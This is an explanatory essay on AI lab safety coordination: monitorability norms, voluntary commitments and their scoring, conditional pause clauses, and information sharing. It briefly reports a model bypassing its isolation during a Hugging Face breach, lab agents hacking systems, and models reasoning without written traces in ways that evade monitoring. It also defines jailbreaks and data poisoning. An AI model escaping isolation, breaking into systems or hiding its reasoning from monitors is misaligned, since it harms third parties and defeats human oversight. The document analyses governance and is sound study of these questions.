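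Even perfect compliance would not keep models easy to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes made models better at reasoning without writing anything down. Other parts of training can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

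The issue had already become public in September 2026, when Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's own new model, Astra, used "recurrent depth". A model using this technique typically runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word, so more of the work can happen without appearing in its written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

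Critics used the joint paper against OpenAI. Marcus (2026) quoted it in *Red Alert* when he accused the company of being about to cross a safety red line. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper, himself warned against a race into unmonitorability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. When no agreement backs a norm, public criticism like this is how it gets enforced. But the paper's recommendations were only that developers consider the effects of their decisions and report on them, so a company can comply and still go ahead. The labs have settled on a narrow rule against penalising reasoning, but have no comparable rule against designs that need less of it.

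### When labs copy a retreat

Labs can also follow one another in loosening rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four gradually reversed their positions between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

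Imitation works just as well in this direction. Each reversal makes the next one easier, because employees who object can point to fewer companies that still refuse, and because a company that refuses now loses the contract to a rival. But shared pressure explains the pattern at least as well. All four companies faced the same large customer, the US military, and the same argument that democracies should not fall behind China. If their internal debates dwelt on competitors' contracts, that would be evidence of imitation.

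The retreat was only partial. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. A lab will sometimes give up business for a principle, but the refusal would become a norm only if rivals turned down the same work on the same terms. The limits that Anthropic kept are also hard to police. Asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

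The same four companies have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic has long argued that imitation can raise standards, in what it calls a "race to the top". The first lab to adopt a safety practice gains an advantage with customers, recruits and regulators, and rivals copy the practice to cancel that advantage. The first lab then has to find another practice if it wants to stand out, so standards rise while the labs continue to compete.

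The argument better explains why a practice spreads than why it lasts. Once every lab has copied a practice, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, and the only reason left to keep it is the penalty for being seen to drop it. There is no penalty if outsiders cannot see the breach. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the penalty from criticism, resignations and lost customers would have to exceed the 2 points a lab gains by cutting corners while its rival is careful. Mild disapproval can sustain a practice that burdens a lab only slightly, but public opinion alone may not be enough to sustain one that might lose it the lead.

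Critics object that labs stop copying practices that become burdensome, and the record mostly supports them. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards and oversight in some form, but a third lack conditions for halting development. Labs agreed not to interfere with models' written reasoning, yet OpenAI adopted a more capable design that appears to make less use of it. Four labs have weakened their promises to pause unilaterally, potentially the most burdensome of all.

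The "monitorability tax", the training efficiency or performance that a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable, is not fixed, however. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses this tax and lists possible techniques for preserving readable reasoning, few of which anyone had tested. The experiments in *Monitorability Is Trainable* suggest that developers can improve monitorability without training against a particular monitor. A lab that found and published a way to do this with little loss of efficiency or performance would probably do more for the norm than one that only set an example by accepting a large loss.

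Practices that labs copy from one another can also give lawmakers a model for legislation. SB 53 requires companies to describe capability thresholds, which labs had used for two years before the law passed. Constantin notes that the EU's code of practice turns the joint paper's request for reports on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office. Through such rules, a practice that only the more careful labs would have kept up voluntarily can reach some labs that would never have copied it.

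Another objection is that Anthropic itself adds to the pressure on labs to move quickly. Its example influences rivals because its models are among the best, so the argument for leading on safety is also an argument for staying at the frontier. Its strategy therefore reduces risk only if the practices that rivals copy from it, and would not have adopted anyway, lower risk by more than the added pressure raises it.

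## Joint public commitments and how well they are kept

A lab that copies a rival's safety practice can drop it later without breaking a promise. A joint public commitment should be harder to drop, because several companies have signed the same text and anyone can compare it with what they do. Leading developers have signed three such texts with governments: the voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026.

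### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the 2023 White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The signatories made eight promises. They promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change.

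At first these promises covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so they applied to no product then on the market. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Under the original wording, a company behind the leaders could have kept releasing new models without the promises covering any of them.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. Seven of them were new, including Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) of China. Of the three texts, only this one has a Chinese signatory. The main promise was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

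The Accord has six signatories, all American. They include Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which are. The text is one page long, followed by a page for signatures.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | 16 companies, with a few more later | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI |
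| Looking for dangers | Internal and external red-teaming | Assess severe risks against thresholds | Monitor capabilities and behaviour in training and deployment |
| If a model proves too dangerous | No explicit promise to hold it back | Do not develop or deploy it | Fix the problems found |
| Role of outsiders | Expert testers, rewards for reporting flaws | Each company explains how it involves them, if at all | An independent auditor or evaluator |
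| What the public gets | Reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | A safety framework | Nothing specified in the four layers |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework | None at signing; first dates set in December |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor the company hires, and its own board |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

The Accord is the first of the three to assign anyone to check compliance. But it contains less detail than the 2023 text about what the public will learn, since the auditor reports to the company's board.

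### The Accord's four layers

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
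2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies already control their financial accounts in much this way, but the law requires those audits, professional standards define what the auditor must examine, and an auditor who signs off false accounts can be sued. AI audits under the Accord have no such legal requirement, professional standards or liability. A startup called AIUC laid some groundwork in 2025 by releasing a standard for AI safety audits, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

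Deutscher also points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the Accord's practices. Internal controls are the clearest example, but they do not always work. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

The two outer layers would change more. In mid-2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. They also found that OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group, that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment decisions, and that xAI had not named a decision-maker or oversight body. A board committee that insisted on repairs would depart from current practice at these companies.

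The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings partly duplicate the Frontier Model Forum, but they include Nvidia and SpaceXAI.

President Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding", a phrase with no legal force. He seems to have meant that the companies' own interests would hold them to it: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He added that the companies would be "policing each other", but none of the four layers lets one signatory inspect another, so a company would usually learn of a rival's lapse from the news. At the same event, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described the text as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

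Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The next official step came from a different body, the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. It met the six companies on 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, and they agreed the Accord's first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

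- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates make the Accord much easier to check, because a company that has no auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline. But the dates apply only to setting up the layers, and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and hear nothing from its auditor for a year. The wording is also weakest on the board committee, which would be the greatest change. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories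 "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the committee meet.

None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so the Accord has no compliance record yet. The two older texts do.

### What makes a commitment testable

A commitment is testable if two people who look at the same evidence would agree on whether the company had kept it. The 2023 commitments often fail this test. When Wang and colleagues scored the signatories, two of them independently answered the same 480 yes-or-no questions and disagreed on 117, almost a quarter. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail companies published.

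One promise, "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", was so general that the researchers had to invent a standard for scoring it. They looked for a named team and for documents indicating that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI, the best performer overall, failed, but it could fairly reply that it had never agreed to that standard.

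Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. It should also suit the company's business, since a promise to guard model weights means little to a firm that mostly uses other companies' models. The public should be able to verify it, for instance through a report, published six months after signing, on what the company has done.

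The Accord's third layer shows what this would take. The signatories agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. A testable version might read:

> By 30 June 2027, and every six months after that, the company will publish a report by an outside auditor that earns less than 5% of its income from the company. The report will cover every model that customers or more than 100 employees used during the period. For each control in the company's published standards, it will state how the auditor tested it and whether it worked. It will list anything the company refused to show the auditor. The company may remove passages for security reasons, but the auditor will state whether they affect its conclusions.

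The numbers are illustrative. With this version, a journalist could find out on 1 July whether the report existed, which models it covered and what the company had withheld. It would still take an expert to judge whether the auditor had done a good job.

Precise commitments have drawbacks too. A company could restrict a dangerous model to 99 employees and still comply with the clause's wording. Precise terms also become outdated quickly. The first version of the 2023 text defined its scope partly by naming leading models of the day, such as GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, and the White House replaced that definition within two months. Companies may also refuse to sign anything this specific, in which case a vague promise is realistically the only kind they will make.

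### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for an indicator only if material the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it was met. They ignored leaks and press reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the individual promises varied even more:

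| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper's two figures for weight security differ because one company, Palantir, scores zero in the text and full marks in the detailed results. Security is the weakest area on either figure.

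The top score is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which is better evidence of what they do for some promises than for others. Rewards for reporting flaws work only if outsiders know about them, so a company that has published nothing about such a scheme probably doesn't have an effective one. The 34% average is therefore fairly strong evidence of neglect. For security, however, a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights, and the 2023 text didn't require it to. A score of zero there could mean either that security is poor or that the company is sensibly keeping the details secret.

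The scoring could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the goal. Meta, for example, earned its point on protecting children by partnering with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

Companies' accounts of their own compliance were even more generous. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the promise to share information, but the researchers counted only sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

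A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which any company selling a product would do anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership may not explain the gap, since the Forum's entry requirements select for good practice and most members are large firms with staff to document what they do. To find out what the commitments achieved, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

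### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either has published a safety framework or has not. Of the nine leading developers that the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026, seven had signed, and five of those had published a framework. The other two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, had not done so about 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had neither signed nor published a framework.

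Five out of seven is a better record than most of the 2023 promises achieved. The clear wording and the date probably helped, though legal deadlines in America and Europe probably did too. Mistral had no framework even though it also faced the European rules.

Outsiders have much less evidence about whether a company follows its framework than about whether it has published one. According to the Institute's tracker, Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented their frameworks, while implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI was still in progress. Anthropic's rating, at least, is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

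### The AI Safety Index

The Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than formal promises. For the July 2026 edition, the Institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They drew on company documents, press reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades.

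| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems, including loss of human control. No company did better than D+.

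Grades like these depend heavily on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel less worried about existential risk might have graded that area more leniently or given it less weight. Mistral objected that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights openly and let customers add their own safety controls. That could explain some of Mistral's low grades, but not why it lacks the framework it promised in Seoul.

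The order of the leading companies seems more reliable than their grades. Wang and colleagues used a different method and also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. But both projects relied largely on public documents, so they could share a mistake. The Institute acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

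OpenAI shows how wide that gap can be. The Index praised the breadth of its testing and ranked it first for risk assessment, but was published in the same month as the hacks by OpenAI's agents. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported in September that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. A reader of OpenAI's public documents could not have known about those warnings. The Index still has some use, since the lowest-ranked companies may have had similar problems and less testing to reveal them. But a good grade is weak evidence that a company acts on what its tests and staff report.

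### Promises that companies rewrite

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it, as four American companies did with their pledges to pause. According to the Index's reviewers, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to rivals. Google DeepMind dropped the pause commitments that earlier versions of its framework contained, and Meta weakened its own. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

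The Seoul text made it easy for companies to loosen their safety frameworks. They promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks exceeded certain thresholds, but each company set its own thresholds and could revise them. A company that loosens its framework before releasing a model may therefore comply with every document in force at release, and a researcher who checks only the current version would find no breach.

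Dated copies of each framework would at least make changes visible. Requiring companies to publish any weaker version six months before it took effect would also stop them from relaxing a rule simply because a finished model had failed to meet it. Companies could still change their minds when they learned something new, and outsiders would have time to object.

### What a vague promise is good for

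Defenders of these texts can reply that even a vague promise creates an expectation that staff, journalists and lawmakers can use later. Johnson made a similar point when he told reporters that the Accord "sets forth expectations". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", and the text mentions that its measures might eventually become law.

The record gives this reply some support. The 2023 commitments had no means of enforcement, yet two years later researchers used their wording to publicly rank 16 companies. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody released the companies from the promises his administration had obtained. The pause pledges made news in July 2026 because companies had once put them in writing. California later made safety frameworks compulsory. The Accord had no dates in September but five dated milestones by December.

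There is less evidence that such pressure changes what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, but he is not a neutral source and gave no example. Wang and colleagues warn that a voluntary promise can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. If lawmakers take that as a reason to wait, a vague promise could delay the rules its defenders hope it will lead to.

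The expectation is also most useful when the promise is specific. Mistral cannot dispute that it promised a safety framework by February 2025 and did not publish one. Accusing a company of failing to "empower" its safety team would be less damaging, because that promise is vague. The December and January milestones could make parts of the Accord more specific, provided that each company names its auditor and publishes its standards. If the companies disclose neither, outsiders will have only their word that they met the deadlines.

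## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A lab that worries about losing ground to rivals can make its promises depend on what those rivals do. With a matching clause, the lab promises to be stricter if others are, for example by delaying its next model if its competitors delay theirs. With a relaxing clause, it reserves the right to be less strict if others are, for example by removing a safeguard if a competitor releases a similar model without one.

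### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. This is unusually demanding for a promise that depends on what a rival does. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

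That trigger suits a race with one clear leader. The leading US companies are now rarely more than a few months apart, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in a recent essay (covered in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Several labs could therefore pass the two-year test at about the same time, and OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival was far enough ahead and careful enough to deserve its help.

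It is unclear whether the clause still applies. After OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview about the change, described the Charter as still binding, and the text was still on the company's website in June 2026. But in April 2026, Altman (2026) published a newer statement of OpenAI's aims, *Our principles*, that did not mention the promise. He wrote only that he expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside. The newer statement does not repeal the Charter, but a company that planned to keep such a demanding promise would probably have mentioned it.

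When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause that allows it to relax its safety requirements. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism despite these conditions.

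Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because it lets outsiders see when OpenAI uses the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose one careless release creates a 10% chance of disaster, and four other labs would each add two percentage points by loosening their rules. Each lab could fairly call its addition small, but together they would raise the risk to 18%.

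In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

Google DeepMind added a broader clause in February 2025, when it revised its Frontier Safety Framework to warn that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company's original approach was to go first and hope that others followed. Meta also weakened its pledge to pause, but Axios did not report that Meta had tied the pledge to what rivals do.

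### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold back dangerous models almost regardless of what its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the one exception, set out in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

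Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, made rivals' behaviour central. Anthropic (2026) now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. The version in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Its appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

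| If Anthropic has strong evidence that... | it will... | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| no competitor will soon have a highly capable model like its own | require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| every competitor with such a model can make that argument | match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
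| one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it | No |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic's test for such acceleration is a doubling of the usual rate of progress.

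The appendix also leaves out the hardest case, a close race in which one rival with a comparable model is careless. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead to give up nor uniformly careful rivals to match. For cases the appendix does not cover, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". However, if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway, approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy is not enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

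Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company's tests were also less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial did not settle whether the risk was high. The federal government had made little progress on safety. Some safeguards were also beyond any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

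Only some of these reasons support making the promise depend on rivals. An inconclusive test is a reason to improve the test, or to be cautious in the meantime, whatever competitors do. The argument about pace does concern rivals, but Anthropic changed the promise in anticipation of a situation it feared but acknowledged had "not yet arisen".

thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded labs' safety promises in general were worthless. Semafor reported that a member of Anthropic's board defended flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A critic could reply that a promise to pause is meant to bind a company in the same way,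 since the company will most want to abandon it when competition is fiercest.

### How one lab's decision spreads

When several labs make conditional promises, the outcome can depend heavily on one lab. Suppose five labs are considering the same safety practice. Lab A will adopt it regardless of the others. B will adopt it once one other lab has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. After A adopts the practice, B does too, followed by C, D and E.

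Now suppose A also wants one other lab to go first. Then no lab starts, so none adopts the practice. But the average number of others that a lab waits for has only risen from 2 to 2.2, so a survey of the labs' attitudes would find little difference between this case and the one in which they all adopt it.

Relaxing clauses can spread an exit in the same way. Suppose all five labs have adopted the practice, with A's original willingness to act alone restored, and each keeps it up only while the number of others it required still do. If A quits anyway, perhaps under a new owner, E sees only three others and quits too. D is then left with two others when it needs three, C with one when it needs two, and B with none. The damage depends on who leaves first:

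| First lab to quit | Labs that keep the practice |
|---|---|
| A | none |
| B | A |
| C | A and B |
| D | A, B and C |
| E | A, B, C and D |

The most committed lab therefore does the most damage by abandoning its promises, because the other labs' promises depend on it. This partly supports the AI Safety Index reviewer who said Anthropic's retreat undermined frameworks across the industry. But the loosening did not simply begin with that retreat. By April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both added clauses that let them relax their commitments. They may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic's earlier footnote, or all three companies may have been responding to the same competition.

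The labs' actual clauses are more fragile than those in the example. A single careless developer with a highly capable model could trigger OpenAI's relaxing clause, releasing it from some of its requirements. The same developer could keep Anthropic's promise to match its competitors from taking effect, because that promise applies only if all competitors with highly capable models are careful. That developer might be SpaceXAI or DeepSeek, both of which failed the July 2026 Index, if it built a sufficiently capable model.

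### Starting together

The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects on society, issued the company's statement of 4 June 2026 about slowing down if others verifiably did. According to the Institute, as quoted by Felstead, a credible pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

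With the words "we expect that we would", Anthropic forecasts its own behaviour, which is weaker than making a promise. But even if two labs each firmly promised to slow down once the other had, both could keep racing without breaking their word.

An assurance contract could end this stalemate. Each party signs a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. In the example where A wants one other lab to go first, all five labs could sign a contract that takes effect with the fifth signature. Every lab would then have at least as many partners as it asked for, and none would have to be careful alone while waiting for the others.

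The contract helps even in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where two careful companies get 3 each and two careless ones get 1 each. If B has signed, A gets 3 by signing too, assuming both keep the contract, and 1 by refusing, because the contract then never takes effect. Once it is in force, though, A can get 5 by secretly cutting corners while B stays careful. The contract gives the companies a reason to start cooperating, but to deter cheating afterwards they still need to detect it quickly and care enough about future rounds, as in the repeated game.

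The number of signatures required also matters. If the contract needs all five labs, one holdout can block it. If it needs only four, each lab may hope to be the one that stays out and benefits from the others' restraint without slowing down. As a compromise, the contract could start with four labs but let them withdraw if the fifth gained too much ground. That would protect the signatories but put a relaxing clause back into the agreement.

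The Institute's statement could be a first step towards such a contract, but it specifies no parties, deadline or number of signatures. Anthropic's leadership has become less supportive of a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still argued for a slower pace. Anthropic would therefore probably be more likely to sign a contract for a slowdown than one for a pause.

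### Is a promise with an exit worth making?

The best defence of conditional promises is that when one company binds itself alone, a less careful company can take the lead. The Institute said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the chance to deliberate about what comes next. A company that believes this can't honestly promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

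Anthropic's record suggests that a lab can sustain some restraint on its own, though how much is an empirical question. In May 2025 the company activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and it later judged that it had done so at reasonable cost. In November 2026 it disclosed a training delay of at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. It chose the delay without being forced by an incident or waiting for a rival to move first. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It is too early to tell how much the delay will set Anthropic back, and its effects will be a poor guide to those of a year-long delay.

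However, a promise that a lab can drop when rivals are less careful may not constrain it at all. Some developer will nearly always be less careful, so a lab that wants to relax its precautions can usually find a reason. The lab also judges for itself whether the condition has been met. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know which of its scenarios applies.

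An escape clause can also weaken a promise inside the company. Anthropic credits its original policy with forcing it to develop better safeguards, because staff knew launches depended on them. If a rival's carelessness could excuse a missed requirement, the people building the safeguards would have a weaker case for delaying a launch.

But Anthropic could also get out of its old promise by rewriting it, which it did. With a relaxing clause, outsiders at least know in advance when a company might lower its standards. OpenAI's clause also requires the company to announce that it has lowered them. Promises with such clauses should therefore be compared with the promises that companies keep under pressure, which may be less strict than the ones they publish.

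A lab can limit the damage by attaching conditions only to promises that would hurt it too much to keep alone. In September, Amodei (2026) made roughly this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, but left limits on the pace of progress to coordination between companies, with government support. The evaluators could also make the conditional promises harder to evade. If the same organisation worked inside four labs and reported that three had slowed down, the fourth could no longer claim not to know.

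## Sharing information about dangers

Labs can also learn about dangers directly from one another. A company that finds a new way to trick a model into giving dangerous advice has often found a weakness in its rivals' models too, and it loses little by warning them. A company whose model has broken into someone else's computers may have a more valuable lesson to share, but it also has stronger reasons to keep quiet.

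### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope. The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data.
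- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A company might share who the attackers are, how they got in or what technical traces they left.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks or a capacity to act autonomously.

Only member companies can receive the information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, recipients may use it for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include testing models, detecting misuse and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

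Suppose that staff at Google find a form of words that gets past a model's safeguards on biological weapons. Under the published rules, sharing it would work roughly like this:

1. Google's staff check that the finding fits one of the three categories. A jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.
2. Google decides whether to share it. Nothing obliges it to, because the agreement is voluntary.
3. Google passes the finding on through the Forum's confidential channel, which the Forum designed to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.
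4. Safety staff at another member, say Meta, try the same words on their own model. If the jailbreak works, they block it and add it to their tests. They may not use it for product work unrelated to safety.
5. The Forum may combine findings from several companies into something all of them can use, such as a set of test questions.

The Forum's announcement, progress update and issue brief do not specify how quickly a member should send a warning, whether the member can choose which rivals receive it, or what happens to a recipient that misuses it.

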